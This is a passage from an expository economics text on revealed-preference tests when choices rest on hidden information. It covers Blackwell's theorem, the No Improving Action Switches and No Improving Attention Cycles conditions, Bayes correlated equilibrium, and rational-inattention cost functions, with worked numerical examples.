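Requiring continuity can also rule out choices that a convex preference could explain. In another of their examples, a consumer chooses (0, 3) and then (6, 0), which she strictly prefers, and the line between the two bundles touches the edge of her first budget. If her preferences were continuous, she would also prefer a bundle slightly smaller than (6, 0) to (0, 3). But the line from that bundle to (0, 3) passes inside the first budget, where everything is worse than (0, 3). A convex preference can fit these choices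 only if it is discontinuous at (6, 0). This example refutes the claim, part of a 2014 theorem by Cherchye and colleagues, that a continuous concave utility function exists whenever a quasi-concave one does.

Quah and Tang also apply their method to choices between information structures. Suppose a doctor strictly prefers each of two tests to a scan, and the scan is at least as informative, in Blackwell's order, as tossing a coin to decide which test to run. If the doctor never minds having more information, the scan is at least as good as the coin toss. If the doctor's preference is convex, the coin toss is at least as good as the worse of the two tests. The scan is then at least as good as that test, which contradicts the doctor's strict preference. In general, every group of preferred information structures must have a member for which no alternative rejected in its favor is at least as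 informative as any mixture of the group.

Data that satisfy this condition are consistent with a person who has a finite list of decisions in mind and values each source of information by how much it helps with the decision where it helps least. The utility function behind this rule is concave and continuous, although the test assumes neither property.

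## Choices made on hidden information, 1951 to 2016

A doctor who treats a healthy patient may have judged badly, or she may have judged well from a misleading test. Her files record the treatment and the eventual diagnosis, but not what she knew when she decided. To find out whether any test could have made her treatments sensible, an analyst must first work out which patterns of treatment a given test makes possible. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell used such patterns to determine when one source of information is better than another for everyone who might use it.

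### Blackwell's theorem

Lämmel and Shikhman (2019), in *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making*, compare two information structures that we can think of as medical tests:

| Probability of a positive result | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| If the patient is sick | 0.9 | 1 |
| If the patient is healthy | 0 | 0.1 |

Suppose half the patients are sick, treating a sick patient is worth 2, leaving a healthy one alone is worth 1, and mistakes are worth nothing. A doctor who follows test A gets an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4 per patient, and one who follows test B gets 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. If we swap the values 2 and 1, test A gives 1.45 and test B 1.4, so neither test is better for every doctor.

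Some pairs can be ranked for everybody. One information structure is a *garbling* of another if someone who sees only the other's signals could reproduce it by adding noise. In symbols, σ′ is a garbling of σ if

σ′(s′|ω) = Σ_s γ(s′|s) σ(s|ω),

where σ(s|ω) is the probability of signal s in state ω, and γ(s′|s) is the probability of replacing signal s with s′. The noise γ has to be the same in every state, because the person adding it doesn't know the state. The investigation in the judge example is a garbling of the full truth: start with the truth and, whenever the defendant is innocent, report "g" anyway with probability 3/7.

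Blackwell's theorem is that σ is worth at least as much as σ′ in every decision problem if and only if σ′ is a garbling of σ. The "if" part is easy, because someone with σ can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with σ′.

For the "only if" part, we need the patterns of choice that an information structure makes possible. Let x be the probability that the doctor treats a sick patient and y the probability that she treats a healthy one. If she uses test A, treating with probability t after a positive result and r after a negative one, then x = 0.9t + 0.1r and y = r. Her four rules without randomisation give the points (0, 0), (0.9, 0), (0.1, 1) and (1, 1), and randomising gives every point in the parallelogram between them. Following test B gives (1, 0.1), which lies outside the parallelogram because with test A she can treat every sick patient only by treating everybody.

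The line 2x − y = 1.85 separates this point, (1, 0.1), from the parallelogram, because 2x − y is 1.9 at the point and at most 1.8 at the four corners. The coefficients 2 and −1 are the doctor's payoffs in the example. The doctor gains 2 by treating a sick patient and loses 1 by treating a healthy one, because that gives up the payoff of 1 for leaving her alone.

Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, gives the general argument:

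1. Suppose σ′ is not a garbling of σ. Take a menu with one action for each signal of σ′, and let someone who has σ′ always take the action that her signal names. The probability of each action in each state is then σ′ itself.
2. Nobody who has σ can produce this pattern, because the rule that produced it would be the noise γ.
3. The patterns that σ allows form a closed, convex set. (It is a polytope, whose corners come from the rules without randomisation.) So a hyperplane separates σ′ from all of them.
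4. The hyperplane has one coefficient for each action in each state, so it is a payoff table u(a, ω). If all states are equally likely, someone with these payoffs earns strictly more from σ′ than from σ.

The garbling equations are linear in the unknown γ, so Farkas' lemma applies again. If no garbling γ solves them, the certificate is a decision problem in which σ′ is worth more than σ.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell adopted a definition of "more informative" from Frederic Bohnenblust, Lloyd Shapley and Seymour Sherman, based on the losses a statistician can attain. He proved the difficult half of his theorem only for two states. Sherman and Charles Stein then proved the general case for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) gave a new proof without that restriction. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (Perez,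 2017) shows that the theorem still holds when the prior and the menu are fixed and only the payoffs vary. *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (de Oliveira, 2018) extends the result to information that arrives over time or that several people share out among themselves.

### Data that include the state

Ordinary choice data can't separate taste from knowledge. As Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, someone who takes an orange when an apple was also available may prefer oranges, or may not have noticed the apple. Block and Marschak raised this problem in 1960, in the paper that introduced their test of random utility, and thought solving it would take a richer kind of data.

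*State-dependent choice data* are one such kind. For each menu, they consist of the prior probability μ(ω) of each state ω and the probability P(a|ω) of each action a in that state. The analyst has to learn the state eventually, but doesn't have to know what the chooser knew about it. In an experiment, the researcher can set the state at random, as Ernst Weber did in 1834 when he put the heavier of two weights in one hand or the other and asked people what they felt. Outside the laboratory, the observed frequency of each state can serve as the prior if successive draws are independent. In supermarket scanner records, for instance, the states are the prices and the actions are shoppers' purchases at each price.

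With these data the analyst can apply Bayes' rule to an action as if it were a signal. The *revealed posterior* of action a is

γ^a(ω) = μ(ω) P(a|ω) / P(a),

where P(a) is the overall probability of a. Suppose that two states are equally likely and that a woman chooses a with probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.3 in state 2, and otherwise chooses b. She chooses a 40% of the time, so the revealed posterior of state 1 given a is 0.5 × 0.5/0.4 = 0.625. Given b, it is 0.5 × 0.5/0.6, or about 0.417.

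### No Improving Action Switches

Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, a working paper that the *Economic Journal* published in 2015, ask when some information structure could have made such choices optimal. Their condition, *No Improving Action Switches* or NIAS, requires every chosen action to be optimal at its revealed posterior. For every chosen a and every b on the menu,

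Σ_ω γ^a(ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω γ^a(ω) u(b, ω).

Suppose the woman's payoffs are these:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 20 |

When she chose a, she earned 0.625 × 10 = 6.25 on average. Choosing b instead would have earned 0.375 × 20 = 7.5, so NIAS fails. Replacing a with b every time is the perturbation that refutes the theory, and it raises her average payoff over all occasions from 9.5 to 10. She could have done this without extra information, so her choices weren't optimal, whatever she knew. They would have been consistent with optimal choice under some information if she had chosen a at most 25% of the time in state 2.

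NIAS is sufficient because we can build an information structure from the data. For each chosen action a, we define a signal that arrives in state ω with probability P(a|ω). The posterior after this signal is the revealed posterior of a, and NIAS implies that a is optimal at that posterior. If the chooser takes a whenever she receives its signal, she reproduces the data.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose her choices were optimal under some information structure. She may have chosen a after several signals, and at each of the resulting posteriors a was at least as good as b. The revealed posterior of a is the average of these posteriors, weighted by how often she chose a at each. Expected payoff is linear in beliefs, so a is also at least as good as b at this average.

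The analyst loses nothing by pooling all the signals that lead to the same action. The pooled structure is a garbling of the true one, but the chooser earns just as much from it, because she used the finer distinctions only to pick her action. Pooling also makes the test finite. With only one signal per chosen action, a menu of M actions gives at most M(M − 1) inequalities.

Pooling hides where a mistake occurred. The woman in the example should choose a only if her belief in state 1 is at least 2/3. If her average belief when she chose a was 0.625, she could have believed 0.625 every time, or 0.9 half the time and 0.35 the other half, in which case half of her choices of a were right. The failure shows only that her belief was sometimes below 2/3 when she chose a.

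A weaker test, which Caplin and Martin call *No Improving Blind Switches*, compares a person's total payoff with what she would get by always taking the same action. With two actions it is the same as NIAS, but with more it can miss mistakes. Suppose two states are equally likely. Action *a* pays 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, *b* pays 0 in state 1 and 10 in state 2, and *c* pays 4 in both. Someone always chooses *b* in state 2, and chooses *a* and *c* half the time each in state 1. She passes the weaker test because she earns 8.5 on average, while always taking the same action would earn her at most 5. But she fails NIAS because she chooses *c* only in state 1, where *a* would have paid 10 instead of 4.

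NIAS relies on *rational expectations*. The chooser need not know much, but she must understand correctly how her signals, her actions and the payoffs are related. Caplin and Martin justify this by supposing that she has faced the same situation many times and learned from the results. Without some such assumption the theory would be empty, since a sufficiently distorted perception could explain any choice. Because of this assumption, a failure in an unfamiliar situation may only mean that she had the wrong prior. Passing does not show that she made an effort to be well informed, because someone who ignores the state and always takes the action that is best under the prior also passes. Testing whether she chose her information sensibly, given her costs of attention, requires data from several menus.

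### When the payoffs are also unknown

NIAS is linear in the payoffs, so the analyst can treat them as unknowns. In the example, suppose a pays (10, 0) and b pays (0, v), where v is unknown. Choosing a was optimal if 6.25 ≥ 0.375v, and choosing b was optimal if 0.583v ≥ 4.17. So the woman's choices are consistent with any v between about 7.1 and 16.7.

If every payoff in every state is unknown, the test has almost no force. The payoffs

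u(a, ω) = 2γ^a(ω) − Σ_ω′ γ^a(ω′)²

make each action optimal at its own revealed posterior, because switching from a to b then costs exactly the squared distance between their revealed posteriors. So if two revealed posteriors differ, some non-trivial utility explains the data. The analyst needs a reason to link payoffs across actions or states.

Caplin and Martin get this link by separating actions from prizes. An action is a position, such as a line in a list, and the state is the layout of prizes across positions. Utility depends only on the prize, so the same few unknown utilities appear in every inequality.

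A shopper chooses between a top and a bottom position, one holding prize x1 and the other prize x2. In layout g, which occurs 80% of the time, x1 is at the top, and in layout h it is at the bottom. She picks each position half the time in both layouts, so whichever she picks, x1 is at the top with probability 0.8 and at the bottom with probability 0.2. Picking the top is therefore optimal only if U(x1) ≥ U(x2), and picking the bottom is optimal only if U(x2) ≥ U(x1). Only a constant utility function satisfies both inequalities, and Caplin and Martin rule that out, as every test of this kind must.

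If the shopper picks the top position half the time in layout h, her choices in g are consistent with preferring x1 only if she picks the top at least 87.5% of the time, and with preferring x2 only if she picks it at most 12.5% of the time. With more prizes and positions, a linear programme can test whether any non-constant utility fits her choices.

If the two layouts are equally likely, far more behaviour is consistent with a fixed preference. Suppose the shopper picks the top 90% of the time in layout g and 70% of the time in layout h. Her choices are consistent with always preferring x1 and seeing the layout imperfectly, even though she gets x1 with probability 0.9 in g and only 0.3 in h, which looks like a reversal of taste. When she picks the top, the chance that it holds x1 is 0.9/1.6, about 56%, and when she picks the bottom it is 0.3/0.4 = 75%, both above the 50% expected by chance.

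### Several players: obedience

Multiplying a NIAS inequality by P(a) gives

Σ_ω μ(ω) P(a|ω) [u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0.

Game theorists call this an *obedience* constraint. Suppose a mediator sees the state and privately recommends an action to each player. A player obeys if she can't gain by taking a different action, given what she learns from her recommendation about the state and the other players' recommendations. With one player, this condition is NIAS. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* extends the correlated equilibrium of the two drivers by letting the recommendations depend on the state. It requires that all players obey and that the states have their prior probabilities.

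*Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) shows that these are exactly the outcomes that can arise when players act optimally on some information. (Françoise Forges had studied such outcomes in 1993 as "universal Bayesian solutions".) The proof follows the one for NIAS. Averaging a player's optimality conditions over all the signals after which she takes a given action gives the obedience constraint for that action. Conversely, if the obedience constraints hold, the recommendations themselves can serve as the information structure.

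The constraints are linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find the limits on what any information could bring about. Oyama (2023), in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, considers two firms that may invest in a market that is equally likely to be good or bad. With numbers filled in, a firm that stays out gets 0, and one that invests gets:

| | Bad market | Good market |
|---|---|---|
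| Alone | −1 | 0.5 |
| Together with the other firm | −0.8 | 0.7 |

Neither firm invests if they know nothing about the market. With full information, both invest half the time, so one firm invests on average. The highest average that any information can achieve is 1.875 firms. To achieve it, the mediator recommends investing to both firms whenever the market is good and 87.5% of the time when it is bad. A firm that invests on this recommendation just breaks even on average.

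The proof that 1.875 is the limit uses duality. Obedience implies that each firm's investments earn at least 0 on average. The average number of firms that invest therefore can't exceed the average of that number plus 1.25 times the firms' combined earnings. In a bad market, this sum is 0 if neither firm invests, 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 if one does, and 2 − 1.25 × 1.6 = 0 if both do. In a good market, it is at most 2 + 1.25 × 1.4 = 3.75, so its average is at most 3.75/2 = 1.875. If an analyst observed a higher average number of firms investing, no assumption about what the firms knew could explain it.

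If each firm instead loses 0.2 when the other also invests, the limit falls to 1.3 and the best information changes. In a bad market, the mediator now recommends investing to only one firm 60% of the time, choosing each equally often, and otherwise to neither. This raises the profit a firm can expect when told to invest, because the other firm's investment then lowers its profit only when the market is good.

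Using the limit as a prediction, unlike using it as a test, requires an assumption about which equilibrium the firms play. In the original example, a firm would lose money by following a recommendation to invest if it expected the other firm to stay out regardless of the mediator's recommendation, so both firms staying out is also an equilibrium. The mediator gets 1.875 only if the firms settle on the equilibrium with more investment.

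With data on how often players take each combination of actions in each state, the analyst can check obedience for each player. Caplin suggests letting the state be the game itself, so that a player may not know which game she is in. A player who always picks the top row because it is best in the most common game then passes the check, even if that row is a mistake in a rare game. The condition restricts her play only on average over all the games.

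The restriction is tighter if the analyst knows that the players had at least some information, because obedience must then hold after each known signal. Suppose that the woman with payoffs (10, 0) and (0, 20) has a revealed posterior of 0.7 when she chooses a. She passes, since she needs only 2/3. But suppose she is also known to have read one of two forecasts each day, each on half of the days she chose a, and her revealed posterior on those days is 0.8 with one forecast and 0.6 with the other. Then she fails, because she should have chosen b when the posterior was 0.6. Bergemann and Morris define an order on the information of several players, *individual sufficiency*, under which more information always shrinks the set of possible outcomes in this way. For a single player it is Blackwell's order.

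## Choosing what to learn, 2014 to 2026

A doctor can order a second test and a shopper can read the small print, but both take effort. NIAS tests whether the chooser used her information well, not whether she should have learned more. That depends on her cost of information, which the analyst rarely knows. If he sees her choose from several menus, though, he can test whether *any* cost of information would explain what she learned each time.

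Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, a working paper that the *American Economic Review* published in 2015, give an exact test. In their model, a person facing menu A first chooses an information structure π and then an action. Let G(A, π) be her *gross payoff*, the average payoff she gets if she takes the best action after each signal. She chooses π to maximise

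G(A, π) − K(π),

where K(π) is the cost of the information. The analyst knows the payoffs and the prior and has state-dependent choice data for finitely many menus. The cost function K is unknown, but it is the same for every menu.

K can take any form, and it can be infinite for information she can't get. The model therefore covers a person who must pick one of a few ready-made tests, and one who can process only a limited amount of information. It also covers *rational inattention*, a theory Christopher Sims proposed in 2003. In that theory, the cost depends on how much the information is expected to reduce *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty.

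The analyst doesn't see π either, but can replace it with the revealed information structure, which has one signal for each chosen action. This structure is worth as much as the decision maker's true information in the menu where she used it and, by Blackwell's theorem, no more than her true information in any other menu.

### Swapping information between menus

Caplin and Dean's example has two equally likely states and two menus with two actions each. In menu A, one action pays 10 in state 1 and the other pays 20 in state 2. In menu B, one pays 10 in state 1 and the other pays 10 in state 2. An action pays nothing in the other state. The person picks the action that matches the state with probability 2/3 in menu A and 3/4 in menu B. Her gross payoffs, with the information she used and with the information she used in the other menu, are:

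| | Information from A | Information from B |
|---|---|---|
| Menu A | 10 | 11.25 |
| Menu B | 6.67 | 7.5 |

If her information in menu A was worth its cost, then 10 − K_A ≥ 11.25 − K_B, so B's information must cost at least 1.25 more than A's. If her information in menu B was worth its cost, then 7.5 − K_B ≥ 6.67 − K_A, so B's information can cost at most 0.83 more. No cost function meets both conditions, so none can explain why she learned less in menu A, where being right pays more.

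As with the courier, the certificate is a swap, and the unknown costs of information cancel. Her gross payoffs total 17.5 as observed and 17 11/12 if she swaps the information. Her true information may have been finer than the revealed structures, but that can only make the swap more profitable.

The general condition is *No Improving Attention Cycles*, or NIAC. For every cycle of menus A_1, A_2, …, A_J, with A_J = A_1 and revealed information structures π_1, π_2, …, π_J,

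G(A_1, π_1) + … + G(A_{J−1}, π_{J−1}) ≥ G(A_1, π_2) + … + G(A_{J−1}, π_J).

Caplin and Dean proved that some cost function rationalises the data if and only if the data satisfy both No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) and No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC). NIAC is cyclical monotonicity with information in place of bundles.

When the states are equally likely and each menu pays a single stake for matching the state, the gross payoff is the stake times the probability of being right. NIAC therefore holds exactly when that probability never falls as the stake rises.

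### Shadow prices as costs

NIAC is necessary because adding the optimality conditions around a cycle cancels the costs. To prove that it is sufficient, Caplin and Dean use the problem of assigning plants to sites to maximize total profit, which Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann solved in 1957. Menus take the place of plants, and revealed information structures take the place of sites.

1. Suppose there are n menus. An assignment gives each menu one of the n revealed structures and uses each structure once. Any assignment other than the observed one splits into separate cycles of menus. By NIAC no cycle raises the total gross payoff, so the observed assignment is the best.
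2. Now allow fractional assignments, in which menu j gets a share x_jl of structure l. The shares are nonnegative and add up to 1 for every menu and for every structure. Koopmans and Beckmann showed that this freedom cannot raise the maximum, so the problem is a linear programme.
3. Its dual chooses a number r_j for each menu and a price K_l for each structure. It minimises the sum of all these numbers subject to r_j + K_l ≥ G(A_j, π_l) for every j and l.
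4. By the duality theorem, the r's and K's add up to the total observed payoff. Since r_j + K_j is never below G(A_j, π_j), the two must be equal for every menu. So r_j = G(A_j, π_j) − K_j, and the constraints become

G(A_j, π_j) − K_j ≥ G(A_j, π_l) − K_l.

At these *shadow prices*, each menu's own information structure is the best one for it. In the original problem, the prices are rents at which each plant's owner prefers the site assigned to that plant. Here they are the missing costs of information. We give every other information structure an infinite cost. NIAS then ensures that she acts optimally on each signal, so these costs rationalise the data.

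If the person had instead been right with probability 4/5 in menu A, A's information would be worth 12 in menu A and 8 in menu B. The observed total would be 19.5, above the swapped total of 19.25, so the data would pass. The prices K_A = 0.6 and K_B = 0 would solve the dual, with r_A = 11.4 and r_B = 7.5.

### What the analyst can learn about costs

Infinite costs for everything she didn't do look artificial. One might prefer a cost function under which better information never costs less, learning nothing is free, and anyone can toss a coin between two information structures and pay their average cost. Caplin and Dean prove that these three assumptions add no testable restriction, just as concavity adds none in Afriat's theorem. We can change the shadow prices to meet them:

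- We give each garbling of an observed structure the price of the cheapest observed structure from which it can be made. It is worth no more than that structure and costs the same, so she has no reason to switch to it.
- We give each mixture the lowest average cost at which coin tosses can produce it. Its gross payoff is the average of its parts' payoffs, so it can't beat the best of them.
- We subtract the cost of learning nothing from every cost, which leaves all comparisons unchanged.

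The analyst can't go further and assume that better information always costs *strictly* more. Suppose two states are equally likely, and one action pays 10 only in state 1, another pays 10 only in state 2, and a third always pays 7.5. Someone who picks only the first two actions and is right 3/4 of the time earns 7.5 on average. She could have earned that without learning anything, so her information must have been free.

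The data also can't show whether she learned all at once or in steps. Caplin and Dean consider a person who gathers evidence in stages, deciding after each whether to stop. Any such plan produces a distribution of final beliefs, and we can define the cost of that distribution as the lowest expected cost of reaching it. NIAS and NIAC are therefore also the exact test for sequential learning.

If the data pass, the inequalities bound how much the costs of information can differ between menus. When she is right with probability 4/5 in menu A and 3/4 in menu B, A's information costs between 0.5 and 0.75 more than B's. If learning nothing is free, the inequalities also bound each cost. She could have earned 10 in menu A without information, so K_A is at most 2, and K_B, which is at least 0.5 lower, is at most 1.5.

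Longer chains of menus tighten the bounds. Suppose that someone is right 60% of the time when the stake is 10, 70% when it is 20 and 80% when it is 30. The choices at the lowest and highest stakes alone show that the best information costs between 2 and 6 more than the worst. The choices at the middle stake tighten this range. They show that going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds between 1 and 2 to the cost, and going from 70% to 80% adds between 2 and 3, so the total difference lies between 3 and 5. The tightest upper bound is again the length of a shortest route between points that represent menus. If two menus' payoffs never differ by more than a cent and the person uses different information in each, the analyst knows the difference in cost to within two cents.

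The theorem also extends to unknown payoffs. If the prior is known, the conditions are linear in the utilities, and the analyst needs only to exclude indifference between all prizes. Suppose that action *a* gives prize x in state 1 and prize y in state 2, *b* gives the reverse, and *c* always gives x. When all three are available, someone chooses *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2, so she always gets x. When only *a* and *b* are available, she always chooses *a*. If she prefers y, the theory can't explain her choices from all three. If she prefers x, she could have got it from *c* without learning the state, so learning the state must be free. She should then have learned it when *c* was missing too, and chosen *b* in state 2. Her choices are inconsistent with the theory whatever her prior, as long as she thinks both states possible.

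### Costs that are not subtracted

NIAC assumes that the cost is subtracted from the payoff at the same rate in every menu. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) gives a version of the theorem in which the person maximises λ_j G(A_j, π) − K(π), with a positive multiplier λ_j for each menu. These multipliers play the same role as Afriat's and weaken the test in the same way. The data now fail only if there is a cycle in which the payoff in each menu would have been at least as high with the next menu's information, and strictly higher in at least one menu. The original example passes, because B's information would have raised the payoff in menu A but A's information would have lowered it in menu B. For instance, the data fit λ_A = 1 and λ_B = 2, with B's information costing 1.5 more than A's. An analyst who uses this version accepts that effort may weigh more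 heavily against money in one menu than in another.

*Costly information acquisition* (Chambers, Liu and Rehbeck, 2020) studies several costs that the chooser doesn't simply subtract. In one application, information takes an unknown time to arrive, and a chooser who discounts later rewards maximises f(π)G(A, π), where f(π) is the fraction of the reward's value that remains after the delay. When payoffs are positive, taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the test compares products of gross payoffs instead of sums. In the original example, the observed product is 10 × 7.5 = 75, and the swapped product is 11.25 × 6.67, which is also 75. A delay that reduces the reward's value by exactly one ninth therefore explains choices that no subtracted cost can.

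A still weaker theory assumes only that, with the same information, she prefers a higher payoff. In menu A, she chose a payoff of 10 with A's information over the 11.25 that B's information would have yielded. She must therefore also prefer that 10 with A's information to the 7.5 that B's information yielded in menu B. Only a cycle of such preferences refutes the theory, much as in GARP. The example has no cycle, because A's information would have yielded less in menu B than the 10 it yielded in menu A.

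These models mostly allow more behaviour than models that subtract costs. Other refinements still subtract costs but assume more about K, so they rule out more perturbations.

### Moving one belief at a time

Most work on rational inattention assumes that the cost of information is the expected fall in some measure of uncertainty. If H(p) measures the uncertainty in belief p, and the information leads to posterior p with probability μ(p), the cost is

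H(prior) − Σ_p μ(p)H(p).

Such a cost is *posterior-separable*, because each posterior contributes to it regardless of the others. Entropy is the best-known choice of H. In *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, Denti (2022) found the condition for testing this assumption.

The following invented data pass NIAC but fail Denti's test. Two states are equally likely, and a person earns a stake if her action matches the state. When the stake is 10, she is right 70% of the time in each state, so her revealed posteriors for state 1 are 0.7 and 0.3. When the stake is 20, she is always right in state 2 but only half the time in state 1, so her revealed posteriors are 1 and 1/3. She is right more often with the higher stake, 75% of the time compared with 70%, so her choices satisfy NIAC. They fit any cost function under which the information she uses at the higher stake costs between 0.5 and 1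 more than the information she uses at the lower stake.

We can compare 12 occasions on which the stake was 20 and her belief was 1/3 with 12 on which the stake was 10, 11 of them with the belief 0.3 and one with 0.7. The beliefs in both groups average 1/3, so if we swap them, each menu's beliefs still average to the prior. The swap keeps the same 24 beliefs, so it doesn't change the total of any posterior-separable cost. Her earnings would rise from 160 to 168 on the 12 occasions with the higher stake and fall from 84 to 80 on the 12 with the lower stake. She would gain 4 overall, so no posterior-separable cost explains her choices.

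*No Improving Posterior Cycles* (NIPC) rules out every gain of this kind. No reallocation of revealed posteriors between menus may raise the total gross payoff while keeping the average belief in each menu unchanged. Exchanging entire information structures is a special case because the posteriors in each structure average to the prior. NIPC therefore implies NIAC.

Farkas' lemma shows why these are the right perturbations. Let φ_i(p) be the expected payoff of the best action in menu i at belief p. The net value of a posterior is φ_i(p) + H(p). A Bayes-plausible distribution is optimal if some flat surface lies on or above the net value everywhere and touches it at every posterior she uses. (With two states, the surface is a straight line.) If the surface for menu i has height h_i·p at belief p, the conditions are

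h_i·p ≥ φ_i(p) + H(p)

for every posterior p revealed in any menu, with equality for those revealed in menu i. These conditions are linear in the unknowns h_i and H(p).

In a certificate, let x_ip be the weight on the equality for a posterior that she used in menu i, and y_ip the weight on the inequality for a posterior that might replace it. The h_i cancel only if the x's and y's for menu i have the same total and the same average belief. The H(p) cancel only if, over all menus, each posterior appears as often in the y's as in the x's. So every certificate is a reallocation of posteriors that raises the total gross payoff. If there is none, the formula

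H(p) = min over i of {h_i·p − φ_i(p)}

gives a measure of uncertainty that rationalises the data together with NIAS. It is concave because each φ_i is convex, and it resembles Afriat's formula for utility.

In the online appendix, Denti shows that a single linear programme can check all of the infinitely many ways to reallocate beliefs. The programme can also measure how badly the data fail the test. To do this, the analyst limits how much of each posterior may leave its menu, then finds how far the limits can be relaxed before a reallocation becomes profitable.

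### When the prior changes

The flat surface in this argument doesn't depend on the prior. If the prior changes but H stays the same, the posteriors that touch the surface are still optimal as long as some mixture of them averages to the new prior. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, call this property *Locally Invariant Posteriors*. Suppose it is optimal for someone with a prior of 0.5 for state 1 to end up believing 0.75 or 0.25, each half the time. If her prior rises to 0.6, it is optimal for her to change the evidence she gathers so that she still ends up with one of the same two beliefs, but now reaches 0.75 70% of the time.

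A cost with the same H for every prior is *uniformly posterior-separable*. Caplin and colleagues show that such costs capture many forms of sequential learning. Under their narrower class of *invariant* posterior-separable costs, what she learns depends only on uncertainty about payoffs, so she doesn't incur a cost to distinguish two states if each action has the same payoff in both.

To test the uniform version, Denti allows posteriors to move between priors as well as between menus. He considers the resulting condition demanding. Suppose someone with a prior of 0.5 finds it worthwhile to learn the state for certain. Her posteriors are then 0 and 1, and every prior lies between them. If the stake rises slightly and her prior rises to 0.999, under the theory she must still learn the state for certain, though she might reasonably not bother.

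To test the condition, the analyst has to vary the payoffs as well as the prior. If the menu is always the same, each posterior has the same value under every prior, so no reallocation of posteriors can raise the total payoff. A person whose posteriors changed with her prior would still pass, since she might be indifferent between the old posteriors and the new ones.

The uniform version also doesn't fit information that has a fixed price. Suppose a medical test is right 3/4 of the time, and uncertainty is measured by H(p) = p(1 − p). The test reduces uncertainty by 0.0625 on average at a prior of 0.5, but by only about 0.00013 at a prior of 0.99. Under the uniform version it would therefore cost over 480 times less for the second patient, although a laboratory charges both the same. *Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) shows that many costs based on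 posteriors are inconsistent with any underlying cost of running experiments. This matters especially in games, where a player's prior about what others have done depends on the others' strategies and so changes with the equilibrium.

### When only the average matters

A risk-neutral investor cares only about an asset's expected value. Mensch and Malik (2023), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, ask when the cost of information also depends only on that expected value, her *posterior mean*. One such cost is proportional to the expected reduction in variance. Suppose an asset may be worth 0, 0.5 or 1. An investor who is certain it is worth 0.5 has the same posterior mean as one who thinks 0 and 1 equally likely, so a cost based on posterior means has to treat the two beliefs alike, while an entropy cost treats them differently.

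When payoffs depend only on the mean of a belief, any two beliefs with the same mean are interchangeable, which permits more exchanges. Mensch and Malik's condition, *No Improving Posterior-Mean Cycles*, therefore implies NIPC in this case. In one of their examples, an entropy cost generates choices that pass NIPC but fail the new condition.

If NIPC simply used posterior means in place of posteriors, it would reject some optimal choices. Any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is possible, but a distribution of posterior means must meet a further limit. If the values 0, 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, no information could lead the investor to expect 0 half the time and 1 the other half, even though these average to 0.5, because the asset is worth 0.5 a third of the time. The surface that lies above the net value may therefore be a convex curve instead of a straight line,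 bending where the limit holds with equality. Mensch and Malik allow only comparisons in which the limit still binds at those points. They then use Farkas' lemma to prove that NIAS and their condition are together necessary and sufficient.

### Predicting choices from a known cost

In these tests the analyst usually knows the payoffs and looks for a cost. Lipnowski and Ravid (2023), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, ask instead what the analyst can predict if he knows the cost but not the payoffs. For a single menu he can predict almost nothing, because any pattern of choice that the person could produce at finite cost is arbitrarily close to one that is optimal for some payoffs. Ruling out payoffs that leave her indifferent doesn't help, provided that better information costs strictly more and she has enough freedom in what to learn.

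The entropy cost shows why. Suppose the cost is κ times the expected fall in entropy. The optimal choice probabilities then satisfy

P(a|ω) = P(a)e^{u(a, ω)/κ} / Σ_b P(b)e^{u(b, ω)/κ}.

If every action has positive probability in every state, the payoffs u(a, ω) = κ log(P(a|ω)/P(a)) satisfy this equation. So no such data from one menu can refute the cost, whatever κ is.

But choices from one menu can reveal enough about payoffs to predict choices from smaller ones. Suppose κ = 1, the states are equally likely, and someone chooses with these probabilities:

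| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| State 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Under the formula, the payoff from *a* is log 1.5 in state 1 and log 0.5 in state 2. The payoffs from *b* are the reverse, and the payoff from *c* is 0 in both states. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs in a state wouldn't affect her choices. If we remove *c*, she should choose *a* 75% of the time in state 1 and 25% in state 2. If we remove *b* instead, she should learn nothing and always choose *c*. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, for a broad class of smooth cost functions, choices from the full menu often determine choices from every smaller menu in this way.

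The same reasoning lets the analyst test a particular cost function without knowing the payoffs. Under the entropy cost, the analyst can infer the difference between the payoffs of *a* and *b* in each state from choices from {*a*, *b*}. Choices from {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *a*} give the other two differences, and the three must sum to zero around the cycle. Lipnowski and Ravid derive such equations for every cycle that links actions through the menus from which the person chose them. The data fit the cost if and only if all the equations hold, and the analyst needs to check only a small set of cycles from which he can build the rest.

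## When only the frequency of actions is seen, 2021 to 2025

The tests of hidden information described so far need state-dependent choice data, which are rare outside the laboratory. An analyst may know how often a judge grants bail, but not how often she grants it to defendants who would reoffend if released.

Choices from many menus can make up for the missing states. In *Random Choice and Private Information* (2016), Jay Lu supposes that the analyst knows a person's choice frequencies for every possible menu. The analyst can then infer as much as if he could observe her information. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025), in *Revealed Information*, ask what he can learn from a single menu. He knows the payoffs u(a, ω) and the frequency ν(a) of each action, and wants to know which priors μ are consistent with them. A prior is consistent if some joint distribution π of actions and states satisfies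 three sets of conditions:

- Σ_ω π(a, ω)[u(a, ω) − u(b, ω)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and b, which is obedience;
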